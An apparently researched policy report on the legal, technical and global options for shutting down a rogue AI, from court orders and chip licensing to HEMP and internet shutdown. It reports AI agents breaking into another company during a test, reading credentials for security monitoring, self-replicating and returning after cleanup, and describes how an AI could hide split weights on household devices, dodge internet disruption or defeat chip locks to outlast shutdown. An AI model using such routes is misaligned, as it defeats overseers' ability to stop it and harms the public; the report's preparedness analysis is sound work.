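Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut an AI's power could fail. Two are backup power and the problem of finding the physical machines, and the remaining difficulties are largely legal and institutional. They write that if an AI escaped its operator's control tomorrow and someone had to cut its electricity, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

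Nobody wrote electricity law with shutting down a rogue AI in mind. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site quickly, or for a computing facility that endangers people thousands of miles away. Emergency powers over the grid exist mostly to keep the power on. The Federal Power Act, for example, lets the energy secretary order power plants to keep generating. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic way to force a shutdown is through the courts.

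American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, sometimes within a day. But the government would have to present evidence, name the right building and explain why the agent in it was dangerous. It took nine days to work out whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, although both companies wanted to know. Colgan and colleagues also find that current policy proposals, including several bills before Congress, deal mainly with who should decide to stop an AI and not with how to carry out that decision.

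They add that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. This matters more than any of the legal problems, because if an agent can set itself up somewhere else before people can detect it and issue an order, shutting it down is unlikely to work.

How much time people have to shut the agent down depends on how hard it is for the agent to leave. Suppose it has a constant chance per hour of getting a working copy onto a machine elsewhere, and would take *m* hours on average. The chance that it is still only at the original site after a delay of *d* hours is e^(−*d*/*m*).

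| Delay before shutdown | Agent needs 1 hour on average | Agent needs 1 day | Agent needs 1 week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37% | 96% | 99% |
| 5.5 hours | 0.4% | 80% | 97% |
| 1 day | almost 0 | 37% | 87% |
| 3 days | almost 0 | 5% | 65% |
| 10 days | almost 0 | almost 0 | 24% |

OpenAI's new rules allow roughly an hour between the first sign of severe trouble and a pause. The company took five and a half hours to start stopping its tests on 19 July, and it needed ten days to find the last version of its model. A fast court order would take a day. The delay includes any time before somebody notices the problem.

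Nobody has measured *m* for a real escape. Palisade's agents made copies within about an hour, but only on easy targets. An agent running on a closed model would also have to steal the weights, which could take weeks or prove impossible. Even so, the first column is a reason to doubt that a judge could help against an agent that already had somewhere to copy itself. A court order within a day would usually be fast enough if the agent needed a week to make a copy.

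### Matching the switch to the incident

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, treats the possible interventions as levels rather than steps to be taken in order. The levels range from the chips and buildings up to the software and communications that let an AI act. Each level has an owner with technical control over the switch, who may not be the AI's developer.

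Each level also has narrow and broad options. A network company can block one internet address or many, and a data-centre operator can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A narrow action on a high rung of the Brown ladder can therefore do less harm than a broad one on a lower rung. For example, cutting the power to one rented server affects one customer, while shutting down a popular model could interrupt the work of millions of people.

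The right choice depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the company that runs it can cut off access or filter the criminal's address. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, several owners may have to take broader measures together, and Feldgoise and colleagues accept that more disruption may then be justified. The agent on leased machines is an intermediate case. The data-centre operator could stop it alone with a narrow action, but has no special knowledge of AI and may never have heard of the problem.

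Before giving an order, officials would have to find out where the incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who could carry that out and how to reach them. Afterwards, they would have to check that it had worked. After OpenAI's staff rebuilt the server their agents had captured in July, the agents were back on the internet within two days.

Grid regulation could provide some of these answers. NERC has drafted rules that would require owners and operators of data centres to register if the sites draw at least 50 megawatts from high-voltage lines. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, but officials could also use the register to find out whom to call. It would cover a site large enough to train a trillion-parameter model in three months, but miss many of the smaller sites that could run one, since a single server with eight chips draws only about 10 kilowatts.

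### Emergency plans

Research on preparing for such an emergency is fairly recent. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government could detect and prepare for urgent threats from AI, with loss of control as one of three scenarios. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), examined loss of control in more detail. It found that governments and developers had no shared framework for recognising loss of control, and that companies' safety frameworks took different approaches to escalation. None of the companies' frameworks settled when an incident should trigger an emergency response.

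The RAND researchers considered firewalls, malware detection and similar tools essential but possibly insufficient, and warned that containment might fail if an AI had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. They recommended that developers write clear escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain an AI quickly. They wanted governments to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, consider compulsory incident reporting, and protect employees who raise the alarm.

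Developers have since put some of this into practice, mostly after incidents. Under a new OpenAI rule, staff who can't quickly dismiss a severe alert should pause the activity. RAND had found this kind of threshold missing, but the rule applies only inside one company and still depends on people to act. Anthropic's 40 simulated attacks resemble the exercises RAND recommended, but they tested whether monitors would notice an attack more than whether people could stop one.

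Governments have done less that would help in the first few hours. In November 2025 CNAS, a Washington think tank, called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but a high-level blueprint that left open who had the authority to do what. Eleven months later Colgan and colleagues still could not find a fast, lawful way to cut an AI's power. China added "prevent loss of control" to the principles of its AI safety framework in 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but a principle doesn't specify what a data-centre operator should do. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for managing these incidents, observes that very little work addresses what to do once an AI is operating outside human control.

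Much of the missing preparation is ordinary and cheap. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work. A data-centre operator could agree with its customers in advance on what evidence would justify switching off their machines, who may request a shutdown at night, and who pays if the alarm is false. Without such an agreement, the operator would probably call a lawyer before acting, so having one might cut the time needed to stop the agent on leased machines to minutes.

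## Kill switches built in advance, in chips and in law

Agreements like these help people use the switches a data centre already has. The makers of nuclear weapons go further and build in a lock, so the weapon can't work until someone in authority unlocks it. Engineers have proposed similar locks for AI chips, and some legislators want to make developers prove they can shut their models down.

### The locks on warheads

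American nuclear warheads have a lock called a permissive action link. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons kept with allies in Europe, because officials worried that an ally or a single officer might use one without permission. Until someone enters the right code, the link blocks the circuit that arms the warhead. Too many wrong codes disable the weapon. If the code had six digits and the lock allowed ten attempts, a thief who guessed would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Designers also put the link deep inside the warhead, so that anyone who tries to bypass it will probably wreck parts the weapon needs.

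A thief with a good workshop and plenty of time might still get past the lock, but it only has to hold until soldiers recover the weapon. It also helps that a warhead cannot try codes on its own lock or persuade an officer to read one out. An AI might do both, and OpenAI's agents have already read credentials for the company's own security monitoring.

People can defeat a lock too. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that the US Air Force for years set the unlocking code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros because commanders worried more about delay than an unauthorised launch. The Air Force denies this.

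The codes enforce the rule that only the president can order a nuclear launch in the United States. Gibbons compares this power to that of AI company heads such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who can decide alone to release a model that might harm millions of people. She notes that the harm from a model comes later and less directly, through large-scale misuse. Some members of Congress want to require more than one person's consent before the United States uses nuclear weapons first, and some other nuclear powers already involve more than one person in launch decisions.

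Locks on nuclear weapons and launch authority control the start of an attack. Once a missile has left its silo, nobody can call it back. Stopping an AI is harder, because a kill switch has to work on a system that is already running and may already have caused trouble.

### Chips that need permission to run

A rogue AI would be easier to shut down if its chips stopped working unless someone kept giving them permission. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal by the think tank CNAS for AI chips that need a valid "operating license". Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested a stricter version to Hall, in which each data-centre chip stops working unless it receives a message every minute. A rogue AI might be able to block an order to stop, but blocking these messages would shut down the chips it runs on.

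A licence could work as follows:

1. An authority writes a short message containing the chip's serial number and an expiry time, and signs it with a secret key.
2. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer stored in it. The public key can confirm a signature but can't produce one.
3. A counter in the chip runs down to the expiry time, and the chip asks for a new licence before then.
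4. If no valid licence arrives, the chip stops calculating or becomes too slow to be useful.

The authority could instead broadcast one signal to every chip, but then it could only stop all of them or none. With separate licences, it could stop just the chips in a single building. If ten million chips each renewed a licence every minute, the authority would have to sign about 167,000 messages a second, which a large internet service could handle.

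The length of the licence matters more. A short licence stops a rogue AI quickly, but it also lets a brief fault in the licensing service stop everyone else's chips. The table assumes that every chip holds a nearly full licence when the authority refuses to renew it, and that the AI would need a day on average to get a working copy onto a machine elsewhere.

| Length of licence | Chance that the AI has not copied itself when its chips stop | Fault in the licensing service that would stop every chip |
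|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | Longer than 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 96% | Longer than 1 hour |
| 1 day | 37% | Longer than 1 day |
| 1 week | 0.1% | Longer than 1 week |

A service that works 99.99 percent of the time is still down for about 53 minutes a year. If all that downtime came in a single outage, one-minute licences would shut down AI worldwide for most of an hour, while one-hour licences would narrowly avoid a shutdown. Mass shutdowns can happen by accident, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Licences of about an hour look like a reasonable compromise, at least for an AI that needs a day to escape.

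### What could go wrong with the chips

The chips already in use have no such lock. Suppose there are ten million of them when locks become compulsory, and the total number of chips then doubles every year. After three years, the unlocked chips would be an eighth of the total, even if none had worn out. A developer would have trouble assembling enough of them for the largest training runs, but together the unlocked chips could run 1.25 million copies of a trillion-parameter model, at eight chips each. Locks would therefore restrict training long before they left an escaped AI with no unlocked chips to run on.

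A lock built into a chip is also vulnerable to tampering. Soldiers guard a warhead, but a chip's owner can keep it for years and take it apart in private. Owners of games consoles have repeatedly defeated locks of this kind. The risk depends on who is trying to get round the lock. A government that wants to run its chips without permission can assign a laboratory to the problem. An AI in somebody else's data centre can't physically tamper with the chips, so it would need a flaw it could exploit through software, or a person willing to help.

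Someone could also steal the secret key and issue licences to any chip. In 2010 hackers worked out the key Sony used to sign PlayStation 3 software, because Sony had made a mistake in generating its signatures. Sony couldn't simply replace the matching keys in the consoles it had already sold. The authority could split its key among five holders, any three of whom could sign together. If each share had a 1 percent chance of theft in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of losing three or more that year would be about 1 in 100,000. The risk would be higher if all five holders used the same software, since one flaw could expose every share.

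A thief with the key could keep chips running. An attacker could also shut them down without the key by knocking out the licensing service for longer than the licences last. Such a system would be a very attractive target for a hostile government.

The hardest problem is probably foreign manufacture. CNAS accepts that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate so that all such chips had the lock. China is unlikely to fill its data centres with chips that Washington can turn off, and the United States is just as unlikely to rely on chips that Beijing can turn off. Each government could hold the key for chips on its own territory, but it could then refuse to use it. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators had questioned Nvidia about possible back doors, the company said that its chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have any. Locks would be more useful against smuggling,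 since an authority could refuse to license a chip that had got past export controls.

Parts of the technology exist. Nvidia's H100, for example, can check that Nvidia signed its firmware. According to Scribner, CNAS thinks existing versions would need stronger protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. In September 2026, licensed AI chips were still a proposal, and Nitzberg told Hall that an AI kill switch was "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality."

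Companies can already buy a software kill switch. MuleSoft, part of the business software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but revoking credentials wouldn't affect accounts the agent had opened for itself elsewhere.

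### Bills, orders and a refusal

Legislators can require a kill switch without settling how it should work. The best-known attempt in Congress is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced in the House in July with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a Senate bill and a second House bill, from Representative Kean.

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on 18 September 2026 that revived an idea he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The vetoed bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down fully and promptly.

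Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems. The government rejected the proposal a few days later.

| Proposal | Who must be able to stop what | Who could order a shutdown | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Large companies, the advanced models they offer to others | US Secretary of Homeland Security | Not law; still in committee in September |
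| California's executive order | Nobody yet; it asked experts to consider a requirement | Nobody | Issued; the experts' recommendations followed in November |
| California's recommendations of 18 November | Developers, their large AI systems | State officials, in an emergency | Not law; legislators can introduce bills from 7 December |
| The British peers' proposal | Dangerous AI systems in general | The government, as a last resort | Rejected on 11 September |

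The House bill is the most detailed. It covers systems whose developers used more than $100 million worth of computing power, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems and offer them to others. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, or suspend particular accounts. Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder step after any of four kinds of incident:

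- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from whatever is meant to monitor it or shut it down.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by getting access to its own weights without permission.

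A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and confirm its compliance, which the government would then check. Penalties could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for defying an order, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

These triggers are quite specific. *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a compliance blog post by Bureau of AI, complains that newer proposals from California and Congress assume somebody can recognise an imminent catastrophe, and the specific triggers answer part of that complaint. But Lieu's bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The government could argue that breaking into another company's computers is not testing, but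 OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it was, and nobody would have time to settle the dispute. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face announced the breach, so its drafters can hardly have had that attack in mind. They could fix this by limiting the exemption to what stays inside the test environment.

The bill would also miss the agent on leased machines that Colgan and colleagues describe. The mid-sized firm running that agent probably earns too little to be covered and doesn't offer the model to anyone else. The developer may well be covered, but can't reach the machines. The data-centre operator, who could cut the power, has no duties under the bill. Homeland Security would update the definitions every year and have to consider how developers make weights available, so it might close some of these gaps.

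According to *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu wanted the bill passed in 2026 because advanced closed models were already hacking other companies. If Congress does not pass it before the new members take over in January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the government has improvised. Roll Call reports that in June the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to new Anthropic models using export controls.

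California has moved faster, but it has no kill switch yet either. The September order did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. Newsom named four outside experts to advise on the order, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) listed an emergency shutoff among the ideas they would consider. The recommendations, released on 18 November, say companies should have verified procedures for shutting down their models and the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could use that power when a company refuses to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill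 Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to make "real shutdown authority" law.

The experts also want companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. OpenAI's first security alert came on 27 June, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. A report due within 48 hours would have arrived by 29 June, 12 days before the break-in, while one due within 15 days could have arrived as late as 12 July. But OpenAI's staff had looked into the alert and let the test continue, so they probably would not have reported it under either deadline.

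The British government doubts that a national kill switch would achieve much. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). The government reasons that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026).

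This is a good argument against expecting a British switch to stop an American model, but a weaker one against having a switch. If copies of a rogue AI were running in British data centres, only someone in Britain could turn them off quickly, and other governments would want to know that someone there had the power to do it. Refusing to have a switch also wouldn't protect British hospitals and businesses that depend on foreign systems, since they would still lose an American model if Washington ordered the company to shut it down.

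### Whether the owner would use it

The case for requiring kill switches by law starts from companies' weak incentive to stop their own systems, which Vermeer described. A company that does so loses revenue and lets competitors get ahead. In *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems.

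Some people in the industry are open to mandatory kill switches. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea in September 2026. A company might accept such a law because every large company would have to pay to build and test a switch, so none would fall behind by doing it. But an order to use the switch after an incident would stop one company's model while its rivals went on selling theirs, so a company could sincerely support the law and still hesitate to use its own switch.

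The fines in the House bill might not change that. In the earlier example of a $100 million shutdown, a company that would pay a tenth of the $10 billion damage had reason to shut down only if the chance of that damage was above 10 percent. A $20 million fine lowers this threshold to 8 percent. Lowering it to 1 percent, where the shutdown becomes worthwhile for society, would take a fine of $90 million a day. Homeland Security could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order, which few companies would defy, but getting one takes time.

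Making companies pay for more of the damage would also help. In the same example, a company that expected to pay for all the damage would shut down at 1 percent without any fine. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November to hold it legally responsible for its agents' attacks. But no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so liability works best for accidents of moderate size.

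The incidents of 2026 only partly support the case for a compulsory switch. OpenAI could stop its agents at any point, and wanted to once it understood what they were doing, so a law requiring a switch would have changed little in June. A requirement to hold regular drills might have helped in July, when the company needed ten days to find every version of the model. The California proposal is better than the House bill in this respect because it would make developers demonstrate that they could shut a model down, while the House bill leaves shutdown standards voluntary.

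Feldgoise and colleagues point to refineries and chemical plants, where automatic systems halt a process when they detect dangerous conditions. An unplanned stop at a refinery is expensive too, but engineers set the limits in advance, so nobody has to decide during an emergency whether to accept the loss. Developers could do the same for some events, for instance by automatically stopping any agent that contacts a computer outside its test environment. But no instrument measures loss of control the way gauges measure a refinery's pressure and temperature. Nitzberg expects that people will still have to decide when to shut a system down, possibly before they have all the information.

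An official could also misuse this power by shutting down a company's model for political reasons or in a panic. Under the House bill, the company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and Homeland Security would have five days to answer, with the order in force the whole time. A mistaken shutdown could last about a week, which at $100 million a day would cost the company about $700 million. That is a serious power to give one official, even one who must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

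Stopping a model can be reversed by restarting it, unlike launching a missile. This is a reason to let one person order a stop, but to require several people's consent to launch a missile or release a dangerous model. At present, one chief executive can often release a model, while stopping an agent that has escaped may take a data-centre operator, several network companies and a judge. To encourage officials to act early, legislators could promise companies compensation for orders that turn out to be unfounded. Taxpayers would sometimes pay for a false alarm, but companies would have less reason to fight an order while the AI was still running.

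## Stopping an AI that has spread around the world

If a rogue AI is running on an unknown number of computers in dozens of countries, nobody controls all the machines, so there is no one a government could order to shut them down. It would need a way to act on all of them at once. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines three options: nuclear explosions in space that would damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and programs that would fight the AI. Vermeer told Vox, in *How to kill a rogue AI*, that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work.

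Vermeer assumes that the AI has spread around the world or soon will. He also assumes that officials have already concluded that it is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe that threatens people everywhere and the survival of the American government. His third assumption is that the AI can keep running without human maintainers. This is a strong assumption, because chips break down and power stations need staff. An AI that still depended on people for repairs would be in a much weaker position.

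The assumption of global spread is closer to what people in the industry now expect. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within six to twelve months (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). He meant a botnet that could do billions of dollars in damage, and more if AI became more powerful without safeguards. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist quoted by Ortutay, replies that the agents in the summer's incidents did what developers had trained them to do, in test environments with very lax security. That is a fair point about how those incidents began, but an agent following its training could still be hard to remove once it had spread.

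Vermeer considered only measures with global reach that the United States could take alone and at short notice. He therefore left out local measures, such as cutting the power to data centres, and any attempt to deter the AI or persuade it to stop. He also dropped air strikes and microwave weapons after a brief look, because they would be hard to use on a global scale. These limits suit a president who has very little time and no agreement with other countries.

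### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground sends out gamma rays, which knock electrons out of the air below. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, causing them to emit a burst of radio energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP). The pulse has a very fast part, a part that resembles lightning, and a slower part that can damage long power lines. Vermeer would use the fast part against computers.

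This part of the pulse creates a voltage in anything that conducts electricity, and longer wires pick up more of it. Its electric field peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. That puts 500 volts across an antenna 1 centimetre long, which could permanently damage small components connected to it. A bigger bomb would not help much, because the field levels off at around this strength.

Most computers are indoors, however. A building with metal walls and no windows reduces the field to a tenth, so the same antenna would pick up about 50 volts. Brick and concrete block less of the field but still weaken it significantly. Many devices also have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer doubts that anyone could find out how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off.

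The United States set off a nuclear bomb at high altitude in 1962, in a test called Starfish Prime. Vox reports that the 1.45-megaton bomb exploded about 400 kilometres above the Pacific and knocked out street lights and telephone service in Hawaii. The test showed that an electromagnetic pulse can do damage very far away. But it provides little evidence of how a pulse would affect modern computers, and the bomb was too high to produce the strongest fields on the ground, which generally takes an explosion below 100 kilometres.

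An explosion below that height affects more than a million square kilometres. The field exceeds three-quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them, an area roughly the size of Iceland. Vermeer works through an example in which the attack has to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

150 million km² × 0.1 ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 explosions

This assumes that the affected areas fit together without overlapping. Circles would have to overlap to leave no gaps, which would raise the number to about 180. Covering all the land would take at least 1,500, close to the 1,550 strategic warheads that New START allowed the United States to deploy. The explosions would also have to be spaced out in time, because each one disturbs the upper atmosphere, and the air must recover before the next pulse. Nobody knows how long that takes.

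Far fewer explosions would be enough if people knew which data centres the AI was using. But then, as Vermeer points out, they could cut the power to those data centres instead.

For HEMP to be a sensible choice, four things would have to be true:

- The pulse damages or disrupts enough of the electronics that the AI needs.
- The United States has enough suitable warheads, and missiles to put them in the right places.
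- The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to go on fighting it.
- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

The pulse might well destroy the less important copies. A television box plugged into long cables in a wooden house is probably more exposed than a server in a metal-clad building, but it can run only a small part of a fairly weak model. The most capable copies would be in data centres. In the MIRI paper *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) adds that some data centres have shielding designed to withstand these pulses.

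Meanwhile, people could lose the power grid, telephones and many of the computers they would need to fight whatever remained of the AI. A data centre with working diesel generators could keep running for days after the grid failed, and so might the AI inside it.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. Vermeer writes that without communication beforehand, the attack would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike. Stanislav Petrov doubted a warning of five missiles, but an officer who saw 150 would have less reason for doubt, and the missiles would be real. The explosions could also blind radars, so a frightened government might be unable to check whether more warheads were heading for its cities.

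A forum user called voyantvoid has asked whether manufacturers could attach long cables to AI chips to make them more vulnerable to a pulse. This might make the damage more predictable, but the attack would still risk a nuclear war. A government that could get such cables onto every chip could also require chips that stop working without a licence, and could then shut them down without using bombs.

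### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and for its copies to work together, but would leave the machines intact. The internet has no central switch, because it consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks. Vermeer looks at three ways to disrupt it.

One option is to interfere with internet routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach. The neighbours pass these announcements on, and networks use them to choose a path for data. If the large "Tier 1" companies that run the internet's backbone all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. In October 2021 Facebook withdrew its own announcements by mistake and disappeared from the internet for about six hours, partly because its engineers' repair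 tools depended on the same network.

To do it deliberately, the United States would need control of nearly all the Tier 1 companies at once. Nobody publishes a list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the country. Other networks' monitoring systems would probably detect the change and automatically reverse it or filter it out. A more secure version of the protocol relies on digital certificates that ultimately depend on five regional registries. Someone who controlled the right certificates could make other networks reject a company's routes. But few networks use this version, so revoking certificates would currently achieve little.

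Another way is to attack the domain name system, which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations operate the system's 13 top-level "root" servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, all friendly countries. Vermeer therefore considers attacking the system more practical than interfering with routing.

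Most lookups would keep working for about a day, because many other servers store the root servers' answers. An AI could also avoid these lookups by saving the numerical addresses it needs. In the older and still very common format, each address takes up four bytes, so a million of them would fill 4 megabytes, about as much as a photograph.

The last way is to disconnect cables. Networks plug into one another's equipment in buildings called internet exchange points. The world has over 1,500 of these, by the Internet Society's count. Undersea cables carry more than 99 percent of the traffic between continents, and more than 600 are active or planned. Disconnecting all the exchange points and undersea cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites.

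But traffic is much more concentrated than these numbers suggest. By one estimate, data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, handled 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The AI could still use satellites, connections within countries, and the private cables of large technology companies.

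How much this would hinder the AI depends on what it needs to send. The table compares a good connection with one a thousand times slower, assuming one byte per model parameter.

| What the AI sends | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| A message of 1,000 words | Almost no time | 0.05 seconds |
| A model with 8 billion parameters | About 1 minute | 18 hours |
| A model with a trillion parameters | 2.2 hours | 93 days |

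Slow connections would almost stop a very large model from copying itself, and would seriously delay a small one. They would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating, since sending a plan takes very little data. A partial shutdown would therefore be most useful while the AI was still spreading.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, also sees some value in partial disruption. He agrees with Vermeer that a complete global shutdown would be particularly difficult, but argues that disrupting the AI does not require one, although the AI would probably keep spreading somewhere. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

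These measures would not delete any copies of the AI. Each copy would keep running on its own machine, and people would have to find and remove it without the internet. A shutdown could therefore slow the removal of copies as well as their spread, which could cancel much of its benefit. Companies could not download security updates, and investigators in different countries would have trouble comparing findings.

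A shutdown would also do great harm, because payments, public safety, traffic control and much of the equipment that runs power and water systems depend on the internet. Vermeer expects massive economic damage and significant harm to people unless governments have prepared.

### Programs that fight the AI

Vermeer's remaining option is to release other programs against the AI. Some, which he calls "digital vermin", would compete with it for computing power by spreading from machine to machine and running useless calculations on each one, much as criminals' programs secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. He credits this idea to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. Other programs, which he calls hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it.

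Digital vermin would need to break into machines the AI controlled, then change fast enough to survive the AI's attempts to remove them. If they took up half the processor's time, the AI might only slow to half speed. Taking up memory could work better, because a model that no longer fits in a machine's memory may not run there. Vermeer would ideally include a kill switch so that people could remove the vermin afterwards, but he warns that the AI might find the switch and use it first.

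A hunter/killer AI would have to be good enough at hacking to beat the rogue AI while remaining under human control. Vermeer suspects that the restrictions that keep it under control could also make it lose. Removing those restrictions might produce a second rogue AI. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Vox that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to control AI.

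The hunter's one large advantage would be computing power. A rogue AI might have to gather it from stolen machines, while governments could give the hunter whole data centres. Even a botnet of household devices as large as Kimwolf would have only about a thousandth of the computing power of one large data centre. The advantage would be much smaller if the rogue AI had taken over data centres.

But computing power does not guarantee a way into every infected machine. Guan and colleagues' worm missed more than a third of the machines on a small, badly defended network. That was still a very good result for a worm, but a hunter that missed the same share would leave far too many machines unsearched. As with missile defence, the few targets a hunter misses may be enough to make it fail.

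People have tried something similar with ordinary worms. In August 2003 an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered Windows computers through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia had an expiry date, but its search for more computers produced so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including the US Navy's. It caused this disruption even though Blaster did not adapt to resist it.

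Digital vermin and hunter/killer programs would also have to enter computers all over the world, mostly without their owners' permission. A foreign government might see this as an American cyberattack, and if it were already under attack from the rogue AI, it would have trouble telling the two apart.

Vermeer thinks such programs are more likely to work than the other options, but he calls them highly speculative. No experiment supports that ranking. He seems to rank them higher mainly because HEMP and an internet shutdown perform badly, and because a hunter could in principle remove the AI without wrecking everyone's equipment.

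### Using the measures together

Vermeer suggests combining the measures, since the AI might find a way around any one of them. In his example, governments first release programs to attack the AI, then disrupt the internet to limit its spread, and keep HEMP as a last resort. He accepts that even the combination might fail.

Gruetzemacher separates containment, which takes away the AI's ability to operate freely, from threat neutralisation, which then removes the AI before people turn everything back on. The fighting programs cannot immediately cut off the AI's power, chips or network connections, so he would use them in the second stage, where he expects them to be more useful.

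His order seems better for an AI that is still spreading quickly, because every hour spent waiting for the hunter to work would add more machines for it to search. But the hunter also needs network connections, which a shutdown would cut. Governments could deal with this by cleaning one isolated network at a time and reconnecting only those that passed inspection. That would be slow, and people would be without the internet throughout.

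The clean-up could be the hardest part. Gruetzemacher describes an AI that splits its weights among thousands of household devices and leaves behind a small program to follow the news. When the program finds reports that governments are relaxing their measures, it reassembles the weights and restarts the AI.

This would not take much space. A one-terabyte model divided among 10,000 devices would take up 100 megabytes on each. If the AI instead stored 500 megabytes on each, using the kind of error-correcting code that protects large storage systems against failed drives, any 2,000 of the devices would hold enough to rebuild the model. Investigators would have to clean more than 80 percent of the devices to prevent that. The rebuilt AI would run very slowly unless it could get back into a data centre, but the data centres might have reopened by then.

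Gruetzemacher suggests that machines restart in a limited "safe mode" until people have checked them. The surest method would be to leave the networks off until people had replaced the infected equipment, but he doubts that any government would choose this unless the AI had already done damage on an existential scale. While the AI hid and the economy collapsed, people would be very tempted to switch everything back on.

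Leaders would also need to decide when a measure was worth the harm it would cause. Gruetzemacher's rule is that the expected damage from the AI should be roughly as large as the damage from the measure. This is too permissive if the measure will probably fail. Suppose that an AI would kill 100 million people if nobody stopped it, and that a long shutdown of power and communications would kill 10 million. His rule would easily justify the shutdown. But if the shutdown had only a 5 percent chance of stopping the AI, it would save 5 million lives on average and kill 10 million people. It would save more lives than it took only if its chance of success were above 10 percent.

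Nobody can estimate these probabilities well for any of Vermeer's options. Officials might also be wrong about the AI, in which case they would have caused the catastrophe themselves.

### Whether cooperation would change the verdict

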